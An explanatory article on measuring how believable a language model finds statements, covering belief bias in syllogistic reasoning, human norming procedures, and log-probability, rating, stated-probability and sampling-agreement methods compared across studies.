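# Measuring how believable a language model finds a statement: log-probabilities, verbal ratings and sampled agreement

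## What believability norms are for

A believability norm is a score for how true a particular population thinks a statement is. Researchers collect it before the main part of an experiment. Psychologists who study reasoning have used such scores for decades, because people judge an argument partly by whether they already accept its conclusion. Psychologists call this tendency belief bias, and language model researchers usually call it a content effect. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) found that large language models, like people, called arguments valid more often when the conclusion was believable. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), 12 of 14 models did better when logic and belief agreed, though the gap was close to zero for the strongest.

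To measure the effect in a model, a researcher has to know which conclusions that model finds believable. The researcher can compute the probability the model gives to the words of the statement, ask the model for a rating, or ask it the same question many times and count how often it agrees. This matters in practice because models now judge arguments. *LAMUS* (2026), a study of legal texts, lists education, content moderation and legal reasoning among the uses for this. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models decided legal disputes after reading the arguments of both sides. Testing whether such a model follows the logic or its prior opinion requires correct labels for both the logic and the opinion.

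### Four arguments about cigarettes

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion that relate three categories. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Validity depends only on the argument's form, so replacing "cigarettes" with "teapots" throughout doesn't affect it. The four syllogisms below come from *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983), with "cheap" in place of the original "inexpensive". The last column gives the share of participants in the paper's first experiment who accepted a conclusion of each type.

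| Type | Premises | Conclusion | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
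| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% |

Both middle rows start from the premises that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. Those cheap cigarettes cannot be addictive, so it follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, although that sounds odd. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, and shops also sold cheap, non-addictive ones, both premises would be true and this conclusion would be false. In the real world the conclusion is true, since heroin is addictive and is not a cigarette, and a reader who knows this can easily answer "yes, that follows" without checking whether it does.

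An evaluator who accepts this invalid but believable argument may be judging the conclusion instead of the argument, or may be reasoning poorly. A single response cannot distinguish these explanations, but comparing it with the response to the invalid, unbelievable argument helps, because that argument has the same form with the categories exchanged. An evaluator who misunderstands the form should accept both arguments, so one who accepts only the believable version is using something besides the form. The valid pair detects the opposite error, in which evaluators reject a conclusion that follows from the premises because they do not believe it.

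Evans and colleagues gave 24 undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic one problem of each type. Each problem appeared in a passage of about 80 words, written like a current-affairs article, on police dogs, aid to third-world countries, smoking or wealth. The students had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether the conclusion necessarily followed. They were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 27% of the time when the two conflicted.

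Earlier critics had attributed apparent belief bias to misreading, such as taking "All A are B" to also mean "All B are A". Evans and colleagues ruled out this explanation by using only premises of the forms "No A are B" and "Some A are B", which mean the same in either order. They also gave every conclusion the form "Some … are not …", so a preference for conclusions that sound like the premises could not favour one argument over another.

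The first experiment had only 24 students, but the pattern held in two more. In one, 64 students, some of whom saw the premises without a passage, accepted 86% of valid arguments when the conclusion was believable and 62% when it was unbelievable. For invalid arguments, the rates were 66% and 13%. In the other, the instructions to 32 students put more stress on logical necessity, and the corresponding rates were 91% and 53% for valid arguments and 67% and 6% for invalid ones. The first experiment's 92% acceptance of invalid arguments with believable conclusions was therefore probably on the high side, but the rate was still about two thirds in the later experiments.

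Whether people believed a conclusion consistently affected their judgements of invalid arguments more than valid ones, and psychologists long took this to mean that people reason better about conclusions they don't believe. However, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and concluded that a believable conclusion makes people more likely to say "valid" but does not in general change how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones, although individuals differ.

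### How psychologists norm their materials

Evans and colleagues checked their own sense of what people believe by asking 32 people who were not in the first experiment to rate its conclusions from 1 (completely unbelievable) to 7 (completely believable). Each person rated only four statements, one per topic, so nobody saw the same two categories in both orders. The supposedly true conclusions were rated near the top of the scale, but the supposedly false ones averaged only about one point below the midpoint, which is closer to doubtful than to unbelievable. Evans and colleagues recognized that this alone could explain part of their result, because if people believed the true conclusions more strongly than they disbelieved the false ones, belief would also affect their verdicts more than disbelief.

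The raters have to be different people from the reasoners because each task can affect the other. Someone who has just rejected an argument may find its conclusion less believable. Brisson, Schaeken and colleagues (2018), in *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity*, cite studies in which people judged a conclusion's believability more slowly, and with more errors, when it conflicted with the argument's validity.

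The procedure has changed little since. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, a study of group reasoning in Argentina, Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024) had 47 separate raters score each conclusion from 1 (totally sure it is false) to 7 (totally sure it is true). The believable conclusions averaged 5.97 and the unbelievable ones 1.7, a much cleaner separation than in 1983.

Researchers then usually apply a cut-off to the averages. Brisson and colleagues had 12 people rate 80 conclusions from 0 to 10, discarded the 16 with middling averages and kept the 64 nearest the ends of the scale. *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2024) describes how experimenters in a neighbouring field set a minimum average, such as 5 on a 7-point scale, or a maximum, or keep two sentences as a pair only if their averages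 are close. Statements near a cut-off are called boundary items, and their averages can be ambiguous. A mean of 4 out of 7 can come from raters who are all unsure, or from two groups who are certain of opposite answers. Some studies need statements that people are unsure about. *The Trajectory of Truth*, a study of how repetition makes claims seem truer, had about 20 people rate each of 240 trivia statements to find ones whose truth most British participants would not know.

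An average rating is useful only if a second group of raters would produce a similar one. To check this, researchers randomly divide the raters into two halves, average each half's ratings for every item, and correlate the two lists of averages to get the split-half correlation. Each half's averages are noisier than the full group's because they come from half as many raters, so researchers adjust the correlation with the Spearman–Brown formula. If the halves correlate at *r*, the estimated reliability of the full set is 2*r*/(1 + *r*), so 0.87 becomes 0.93. *CONcreTEXT norms*, a collection of ratings of how concrete English and Italian words are in context, reports corrected medians of 0.962 and 0.967 over 2,000 random splits.

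Amouyal and colleagues found split-half correlations between 0.868, for a set of sentences with ten ratings each, and 0.943, for one with thirty. They treat these correlations as a rough upper bound on how closely a model can match the human averages, since no model can predict the noise in those averages. The bound is loose because the full group's average is less noisy than that of either half. A high correlation is also weak evidence that raters agree about borderline statements, because two groups can disagree about those and still agree strongly overall when most of the set is obviously true or false.

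### Believability, truth and plausibility

Believability, unlike truth, depends on who is judging. *Direct Speaker Gaze Promotes Trust in Truth-Ambiguous Statements* required statements that its student participants could neither confirm nor rule out. The researchers collected "weird facts", mostly from the trivia page of a local magazine, made a false version of each by changing a word or a number, and asked 42 pilot raters how much they believed the statements. One statement was that sniffer dogs cannot tell identical twins apart. Research suggests that they can, but the statement was still suitable because the students did not know whether it was true.

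Plausibility is how likely the event or state in a sentence is in the real world. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, control for it so that a sentence's strangeness does not slow readers down when the study is testing something else. In Amouyal and colleagues' materials, a recently sharpened knife is plausible and a recently sharpened shirt is not. A high rating for the knife sentence means only that the event could easily happen, since readers have no belief about whether anyone really sharpened the knife. By contrast, "Some cigarettes are not addictive" is a general claim, which a reader can hold to be true or false. Much of the evidence on how to measure such judgments in language models concerns sentences like the one about the knife, so it should be applied to the conclusions of arguments only with caution.

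Studies of reasoning in models often merge the terms. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, define a plausible statement as one that is true in the actual world, such as "Some dogs are canines" but not "Some dogs are cats". They treat plausibility as yes-or-no, though they grant that it comes in degrees. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry to a shared competition whose 960 syllogisms fall into the same four groups as the cigarette arguments and are labelled "believable" or "unbelievable" for plausibility. Merging the terms does no harm in the dogs and cats examples, because the facts, the likelihoods and nearly everyone's beliefs agree. But a label based on the facts can misstate what the judge believes about vitamin tablets, or about anything people disagree on.

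### Why norms from people may not fit a model

Even among people, norms from one culture transfer poorly to another. Martín-Luengo, Zinchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Normative study of 500 general-knowledge of true-false questions for Russian young adults*, collected new answers from 155 participants because such questions depend on cultural background and translating them is not enough. Norms also go out of date. *General knowledge norms*, a German update of a question set more than forty years old, mentions an item that still asks for the capital of Czechoslovakia.

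Participants also don't always agree with the researchers who sorted the materials. In *Differential roles of polar orbital prefrontal cortex and parietal lobes*, a study of reasoning with emotional content, each participant first judged the arguments and then rated their conclusions from 1 to 5. The researchers used those ratings to re-sort the arguments for that participant, reasoning that a balanced design works only to the extent that participants share the designers' beliefs.

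A language model may differ from a group of student raters more than any of these populations does. It may lack a fact that all the students know, such as a recent event, because a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, do not change once training ends (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025, *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*). It may hold a false belief that was common in its training text, or be unsure where people are sure. It could also be confident about a statement that left the students guessing, for example if its training text included the research on sniffer dogs.

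Such a mismatch can hide the effect of belief that a researcher is looking for. One of the false conclusions in the 1983 materials was "Some vitamin tablets are not nutritional." If a model believes this and accepts an invalid argument for it, the researcher will record a plain error of logic because the human label for the conclusion is "unbelievable", even though the model's belief may have caused the error.

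Bertolazzi and colleagues guarded against this when they searched the models' internal activity for a representation of plausibility. They asked the models to classify each conclusion as true or false, then grouped the statements by those answers rather than by the correct answers. Conde and colleagues, by contrast, want models to stand in for human raters, so they have to count any departure from the human averages as an error. For someone who wants to know what the model believes, the same departure may be an accurate measurement.

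### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In an example from Conde and colleagues, "picture" is a single token and "picnic" is two, "pic" and "nic". Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its dictionary comes next. The dictionary of Llama 3, a model from Meta, has 128,000 entries. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. This product soon becomes tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 have log-probabilities of about −0.69 and −2.30, which add up to roughly −3.0, the logarithm of 0.05. A value closer to zero means a more probable string.

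Lampinen and colleagues describe a model's prior knowledge as expectations about which sequences of tokens are likely. The log-probability of a statement may therefore reflect how strongly the model treats it as true, although a statement can also be probable because its words are common.

A language model usually writes an answer by sampling, drawing each token at random, with more probable tokens more likely to come up. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At low temperatures the model nearly always picks the most probable token, and at high temperatures it picks others more often. The same question can therefore produce "true" on one run and "false" on the next. Conde and colleagues warn that the answers of many commercial models vary a little even at a temperature of zero, where in principle they should not.

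A base model has learned only to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests, often using human judgments of its answers. This difference affects how researchers can question them. When Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) gave base models choices in *Instructed to Bias*, the models tended to produce more questions instead of an answer. The researchers therefore compared the probabilities that base models gave to a fixed list of answers, but let instruction-tuned models write their choice. They add that a base model's preference for a particular answer's wording may affect its score. When the two kinds of model seem to differ in what they believe, some of the difference may therefore come from how they were questioned.

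## What each method measures

Each of the three methods has several versions, which can rank the same two statements differently. The table shows scores for a true statement, "Some dogs are canines", and a false one, "Some dogs are cats". The scores are based on invented probabilities and use natural logarithms.

| Score | Formula | Canines | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 given token 1) + … | −20.03 | −19.34 |
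| Mean per token | sum ÷ number of tokens | −4.01 | −4.83 |
| Difference within the pair | sum for canines − sum for cats | −0.69 | |
| True/false log-odds | log P("True") − log P("False") | 2.08 | −0.69 |
| Corrected log-odds | log-odds − log-odds for an empty statement (1.10) | 0.98 | −1.79 |
| Degree of belief | yes ÷ (yes + no) | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Expected rating, 1 to 7 | sum of each rating × its probability | 6.75 | 2.05 |
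| Mean of ten sampled ratings | sum of ratings ÷ 10 | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| Stated probability | the number the model writes | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Sampling agreement | "true" answers ÷ runs | 16/20 = 0.80 | 6/20 = 0.30 |

### Scoring the words of the statement

Suppose we compare "Some dogs are cats" with "Some dogs are canines" by summing the log-probabilities a model gives their tokens. The first three words add the same amount to both sums. The model then gives "cats" a probability of 0.001. It splits "canines" into two tokens, "can" with 0.001 and "ines" with 0.5, so the whole word gets 0.0005. The true statement therefore has the lower sum, because "canines" gets half the probability of "cats".

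Dividing the total log-probability by the number of tokens reverses the order. The token "ines" is easy to predict after "can", so it raises the average across the five tokens. If the model's vocabulary contained "canines" as a single token with the same probability of 0.0005, the mean would be −5.01 and the false statement would rank higher again, even though the wording of both statements would be unchanged.

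In a minimal pair like this one, the shared words add the same amount to both sums, so the difference depends only on the last word: log 0.0005 − log 0.001 = −0.69.

Another version corrects for how common each word is. For each token, it subtracts the log of the token's overall frequency from its log-probability in context, then averages the results. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) compares this score with four others. Suppose that "canines", treated as a single token, appears once in every million words of ordinary text, and "cats" fifty times. After "Some dogs are", "canines" is then 500 times as probable as usual and "cats" only 20 times, so the correction favours the true statement. But "cats" is still much more probable than usual, because people often write about dogs and cats together. The corrected score measures how strongly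 words are associated, and the words in a false statement can be strongly associated too.

### Scoring the answer to a question

A researcher can instead ask "Some dogs are canines. True or false?" and compare the probabilities of the two answers, so that the scored words are the same for every statement. The score is the log-odds of "True" against "False", which is zero when the two answers are equally probable. Suppose "True" gets 0.80 and "False" gets 0.10. The score is log(0.80/0.10) = 2.08. If replacing "canines" with "cats" changes the probabilities to 0.30 and 0.60, the score is log(0.30/0.60) = −0.69.

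The model may lean towards one answer whatever the statement. To estimate this lean, the researcher asks the same question with a blank as a placeholder for the statement. If "True" gets a probability of 0.60 and "False" 0.20, the log-odds are 1.10, and the researcher subtracts this from every score. The subtraction keeps the statements in the same order but can change a score's sign. For example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes −0.6, so a statement that looked believable now looks unbelievable. The choice of placeholder may also affect the estimate. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a related method that averages over several inputs without content.

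In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) propose a degree of belief between 0 and 1. They ask the model "Is it the case that…?" and separately add up the probabilities of all the ways to assent, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed", and all the ways to dissent. The degree of belief is assent divided by assent plus dissent. Suppose that, for a statement about canines, "yes" has probability 0.72, other forms of assent 0.09, dissent 0.09, and replies that avoid the question 0.10. The degree of belief is then 0.81/0.90 = 0.90. Counting only "yes" and "no", which Hofweber and colleagues think may be close enough in practice, gives 0.89 if all the dissent is "no". The degree of belief contains the same information as the log-odds of assent against dissent. For example, 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of 2.20.

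Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that a measure should not ignore "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", because these answers also express attitudes to a statement. Yet they see no obvious way to combine, say, a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave hedged answers out because they want to test whether a model hedges when its degree of belief is low. The test would be circular if hedges helped to define that degree. Leaving them out causes a practical problem for borderline statements. If a model puts 0.96 on "possibly", 0.03 on "yes" and 0.01 on "no", its degree of belief comes out at 0.75, because only "yes" and "no" count, even though the model would rarely give either answer.

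Keeling and Street also point out that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different probabilities, even though they mean the same thing. There is no basis for treating either as the right question. A researcher can average over several wordings, but then the choice of wordings affects the result.

### Ratings and stated probabilities

A model can rate statements on the same 1-to-7 scale as human raters. The researcher can average several sampled ratings or calculate the expected rating from the probabilities of the seven digits. Suppose that, for a statement about cats, the model puts 0.60 on 1, 0.20 on 2, 0.05 on 3, 0.05 on 4 and 0.10 on 7. The expected rating is 2.05. Ten samples might contain six 1s, two 2s, a 4 and a 7, with a mean of 2.1. Both approaches estimate the same quantity, but the mean of ten samples has a standard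 error of about 0.6. Taking only the most probable digit would give 1 and ignore the 10% chance of a 7.

Studies of models that grade text offer some evidence for using the whole distribution of scores. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the mean of the distribution over score tokens consistently beat the most probable score. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *JudgeMoE* that scores based on the distribution usually beat a single decoded score. But the best range of scores varied with the model and the dataset, so the 1-to-7 scale that psychologists use may not suit every model.

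A stated probability is a number between 0 and 1 that the model writes when asked how likely something is. A probability of 0.5 means the statement is as likely to be true as false, whereas a middling rating has no fixed meaning. Researchers often average several replies. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) averaged five, each from a separate conversation. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that averaging made forecasts only modestly more coherent, meaning closer to the laws of probability. Averaging reduces random variation but can't remove an error that all the replies share.

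### Counting answers

Sampling agreement is *p* = *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of "true" answers and *n* is the number of runs. Its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the model says "true" in 16 of 20 runs, the agreement is 0.80 and the standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20/20), or about 0.09. The range within two standard errors is 0.62 to 0.98. Halving the standard error would take 80 runs.

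The standard error of sampled agreement is largest when agreement is near 0.5, so items in that range need the most runs. If all 20 of 20 runs output "true", the calculated standard error is zero. This is misleading, because a model that outputs "true" with a probability of 0.86 would still do so 20 times in a row about 5% of the time.

When the answer is a single token, sampling agreement and the answer-token probability measure the same thing. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "True" with the probability it computed for that token. If that probability is 0.80, 20 runs produce 16 "True" answers on average, and the share approaches 0.80 as the number of runs increases. Researchers can therefore use sampling to estimate the probability when a company does not reveal it. They have to decide whether to count answers other than "True" and "False". If 20 runs produce 16 "True", two "False"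 and two refusals, 16/20 estimates the probability of "True", while 16/18 estimates its share of the combined probability of "True" and "False".

Other settings break this equality. At temperature *T*, the probability of a token is proportional to exp(*x*/*T*), where *x* is the raw score the model computes for it, so the log-odds between two answers are divided by *T*. At a temperature of 0.5, odds of 8 to 1 for "True" become 64 to 1, and about 98% of the true-or-false answers are "True". Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, that set contains only "True", which has probability 0.80, so every run returns "True".

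Keeling and Street suggest sampling with a temperature of 1 and a top-p threshold of 1, which leave the model's probabilities unchanged. They say that even with these settings, nobody has explained why the spread of answers should reveal a degree of belief. Sampled agreement is equivalent to token probability for one-word answers, so any doubt about what the token probability means applies to sampled agreement too.

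### When the model reasons first

The two measures part when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The overall probability of "true" is now an average over all the lines of reasoning the model might write:

P(true) = sum over all lines of reasoning *r* of P(*r*) × P(true given *r*)

Suppose that in 80% of runs the model reasons towards "true" and then gives that answer a probability of 0.99. In the other 20% it reasons towards "false" and gives "true" a probability of only 0.05. Sampled agreement will be close to 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.80. But the answer-token probability in any one run is either 0.99 or 0.05, so the model will look nearly certain in a single run and may look nearly certain of the opposite in the next. The probability of "true" when the model answers without reasoning is a third quantity, which may differ from both.

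*Learning When to Sample* (2026) recomputes the probability of each answer after every sentence of reasoning. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found that models concentrate their probability on fewer next tokens when they reason step by step. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, reasoning often narrowed the distribution of scores so much that the mean was close to the most probable score. Leaving out the reasoning widened the distribution and often made the scores more accurate.

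When a model reasons before answering, the answer-token probability mostly reflects whether the answer fits the reasoning it has just written. This is a particular problem for measuring believability, which is meant to be the model's assessment of a statement before any argument, because the model's reasoning is itself an argument.

### Is a probable sentence a believed one?

The simplest objection to using the probability of a sentence is that longer statements tend to score lower whether or not they are true, because each extra token lowers the product of the token probabilities. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) lists this among the method's drawbacks and adds that the choice of correction matters. Hu and colleagues show that no cut-off on the summed log-probability can separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Because sentences can be any length, infinitely many grammatical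 ones must be less probable than any given ungrammatical one. The same holds for truth, since infinitely many true sentences are less probable than the false sentence "Some dogs are cats".

Common words and common messages cause a similar problem. A good model should give "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store" because people more often have reason to say the first, but this difference in probability isn't evidence about whether either person went.

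A second objection is that different wordings of the same idea split its probability, which Holtzman and colleagues call surface form competition. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, OpenAI's GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". But it gives "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada", because most of the probability for the right answer goes to more common names. Similarly, when GPT-3 continues "The bar closed because", changing "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30AM" lowers the log-probability from about −16 to −20. This makes the continuation more than 50 times less probable, although the explanation is just as good.

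Holtzman and colleagues remove the competition by reversing the sentence. They measure the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so" and after "It was 3:30AM so". The scored words are now the same, and both log-probabilities are about −12. A true-or-false question also keeps the scored words fixed and varies what comes before them. "True" still competes with "Yes" and "Correct", but it does so for every statement.

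The third objection is reporting bias, the tendency of writers to leave out what their readers already know. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example of plane crashes, which get far more news coverage than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that texts mention an object's colour less often when the object has only one typical colour. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) offers reporting bias as one explanation for why models have trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones. Reporting bias should also affect the conclusions of arguments. "Some cigarettes are not addictive" could appear as a headline, but hardly anyone writes "Some dogs are canines", because everyone knows it.

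Larger models overcome some of this bias. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the typical colours of 521 objects, using prompts such as "It is known that most bananas have the color". For the 198 objects with a single typical colour, picking the colour that most often precedes the object's name in Google Books was right 43.9% of the time. After five worked examples, the smallest version of GPT-3 was right 19.7% of the time and the largest 82.3%. Google's PaLM rose from 53.0% to 80.8% between its smallest and largest versions. Across all the objects, the smallest PaLM's answers correlated more closely with the counts from books (0.62) than with human judgments (0.53), while the largest PaLM's correlated more closely with human judgments (0.66) than with the counts (0.60).

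These results show that a large model can learn the usual colour of a banana from text that seldom mentions it, but not that the probability of a plain sentence reflects this knowledge. Given a prompt about what is known of most bananas, the model may assign "yellow" a high probability while still predicting that writers will mention green ones.

### What matched pairs cancel

Researchers usually answer these objections by comparing only sentences that differ in just the property of interest. Hu and colleagues justify this formally for grammar. In their account, the probability of a sentence depends on how probable its message is and on whether the writer expressed it grammatically. If two sentences carry the same message and only one is grammatical, the message's contribution cancels out and the difference in probability reflects the grammar.

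They tested the idea on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, as they should be if both depend on a shared message, and the correlation was generally weaker when the sentences differed more in meaning. Models gave the grammatical sentence of an English pair the higher probability about 80% of the time. When the researchers instead compared random grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from the whole set, even the best of the five scores ranked the grammatical one higher no more than 75% of the time.

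The argument applies only partly to belief. People believe or reject a sentence's message, so two sentences that differ in believability must also differ in message, while two that differ in grammar can share one. Replacing "canines" with "cats" changes the sentence's truth, but it also changes the frequency of the last word, the number of tokens and how often anyone would want to say the sentence.

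Reordering the words gives a better match. "All dogs are animals" and "All animals are dogs" contain the same words, so the effects of length and word frequency largely cancel out. Reporting bias remains, because people may have different reasons to write each statement. A matched pair can also show only that a model finds one statement more believable than the other, not whether it finds either believable. Researchers need the latter information to label conclusions.

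### How a correction can remove the belief

Holtzman and colleagues propose another remedy, which is to divide out the probability an answer would have anyway. The corrected score is

log P(answer given the question) − log P(answer given a neutral prompt)

In the bar example, the neutral prompt is "because". An unusual wording has a low probability after both prompts, so comparing the two probabilities cancels the effect of its rarity. Depending on the model, this score was the best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of 16 sets of multiple-choice questions.

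On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, the largest GPT-3 chose correctly 77.2% of the time with the mean log-probability per token and only 53.5% with the correction. Holtzman and colleagues explain that many of the wrong endings fit the topic but are strange in themselves. A strange ending is improbable after any prompt, so the correction cancels its strangeness as it would an unusual wording.

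The correction can also remove differences in believability. Take two conclusions from the cigarette arguments, again with invented numbers. "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" has a log-probability of −15 on its own and −9 after a set of premises. "Some cigarettes are not addictive" has −18 on its own and −12 after its premises. Subtracting the first number from the second gives each conclusion a corrected score of 6. But the first conclusion is about 20 times as probable as the second when neither has premises, and part of that difference may be the belief the researcher wants to measure.

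Subtracting the conclusion's own probability makes sense when measuring how much the premises support it, but when measuring how believable the conclusion is without the premises, it removes the quantity being measured. The correction for an empty statement carries much less risk, because the blank prompt contains no statement for the model to believe or doubt.

### The case for asking the model to state a probability

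Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that even an ideal model's token probabilities should not be read as the probabilities of events. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the right token probability depends on the model's task. A model continuing a story about the coin should write "heads" as often as human writers do, which may be more or less than 70%. A model predicting the next toss should say "heads" every time, because that is right most often, so its token probability for "heads" should be 1. Only a model reporting the chance of heads should give 0.7, and it should do so by writing the number.

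On this view, much of what other researchers call overconfidence comes from training. Further training of the base model rewards individual answers, which encourages the model to put all its probability on the best one. If so, the probability of the chosen answer should be higher than the chance that it is correct, and Wagner and Abend think it is a mistake to expect the two to match.

Believability norms based on answer probabilities would lose information about degree if a model always gave the answer most likely to be right. If it had 60% confidence in one statement and 95% in another, it would say "true" to both on every run. Sampling agreement would be 1 for both, though stated probabilities could still separate them. Real models seldom go quite that far, so their answer probabilities probably just exaggerate their confidence, which matters most for statements they are close to undecided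 about.

Wagner and Abend raise another problem with models that reproduce the spread of human opinion. They imagine a model that answers a question about the shape of the Earth in the same proportions as a survey of American adults: 80% "round", 10% "flat" and 10% "not sure". Its sampling agreement with "The Earth is round" would be 0.80. This would measure the share of people who hold the view, but a model with access to the scientific evidence should be far more certain.

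They admit that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated: statements given 80% are not true 80% of the time. But they add that earlier work found stated probabilities better than estimates from token probabilities, and that better training could improve them. Keeling and Street are less optimistic about the method. The model samples its stated number like any other text, so a single report is one of several it could have given. A model might also learn to write sensible-looking numbers that have little to do with how it treats the statement elsewhere.

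*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's belief about an event from many of its responses and used that belief to predict other responses. Using only one stated probability instead kept over 90% of the predictive performance for the best models, but considerably less for weak models. Stated probabilities therefore seem a reasonable measure for strong models, at least for events like those in the study.

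Wagner and Abend's aim also differs from that of someone collecting norms. They want to know how likely an event is, so their number has to be right about the world. A norm describes the model, so it can be wrong about the world and still be accurate if it predicts how the model treats the statement in other settings, such as at the end of an argument. Token probabilities could in principle predict this better.

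Some language models may not have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a base model has no beliefs in the full sense, because it is trained to match text rather than to be truthful, but that further training that rewards truthful answers could change this. Keeling and Street think it is plausible but unproven that language models have degrees of belief. A believability norm doesn't require an answer to this question, as long as the score predicts what the model does.

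### Words for probability

When a model answers with a word such as "likely" instead of a number, someone has to decide what probability the word means, and people disagree. Some take "possible" to mean a chance near zero, and others a chance near 50%.

Models also disagree about how probable expressions such as "possible" are. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 expressions, ten times per expression. On average the models ranked the expressions as people do, and they agreed closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most from one another on "possible", which they put at about 51 on average, compared with 37 in a summary of 20 human studies. Most models read "unlikely" and "improbable" as more probable than people do, and two small models, Qwen 14B and Llama 3 8B,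 deviated most. Asking for an explanation made most models' own answers more consistent but increased the differences between models.

The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked the same model to turn that word back into a number. GPT-5.5 was off by an average of 4.5 points and Llama 3 8B by 27.7. Always answering 50 would have been off by about 25. A verbal answer from a model like Llama 3 8B therefore carries very little information about degree. A researcher who used one conversion table for all models would mistake differences in vocabulary for differences in belief.

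What a model believes about a statement can also affect how it interprets a word such as "likely". Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, showed 94 people and 10 models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the speaker thought it was. Seven of the models matched the typical human answers better than the average person did. The test was then repeated with trivia statements that were clearly true or false. Whether a statement is true should not change the estimate of the speaker's confidence, but the six best models' answers averaged 7 points lower for false statements, a much larger gap than for people. So if a model describes its confidence in a word and then converts that word into a number with the statement still in view, its belief may count twice. Asking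 about the word separately, as Petridis and colleagues did, avoids this.

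## Experiments that compare the methods on matched sentences

One way to compare the methods is to take pairs of sentences where nearly everyone agrees which is better, and count how often each method ranks that sentence higher. Random guessing gets about half the pairs right. Most of these sentences describe everyday events or test a point of grammar, and none are conclusions of arguments.

The experiments from 2023 and 2024 mostly favoured log-probabilities. They used models that are small by current standards, and small models have more trouble with the extra work of understanding a question. A 2026 study that included larger models found several cases in which asking the model worked much better.

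### Asking a model about the next word

If someone asks a language model which word is most likely to come next, its answer should match the probabilities it already computes. Hu and Levy (2023) tested this in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They measured the probability of "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large", and again after three prompts that asked for the next word: a short question, an instruction to a "helpful writing assistant", and a longer question that put the sentence further from the answer.

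The researchers tested three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The models usually gave the right word a higher probability when continuing the sentence than when responding to any of the prompts.

Hu and Levy then tested plausibility with 395 pairs of sentences that differ only in the last word, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". For the direct method, they compared the probabilities each model gave the two last words. They also prompted the models with both words, listed in each order, and asked which was more likely to come next. The direct method was more accurate for most models. The main exceptions were OpenAI's two davinci models, the most capable of the six, which did relatively well with the longest question.

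Another 735 pairs each contained one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. The direct method again did better than prompting. Prompts that asked the model to choose the better of the two sentences worked better than prompts that asked about one sentence at a time. The less a task or prompt resembled next-word prediction, the more weakly its scores correlated with the direct scores.

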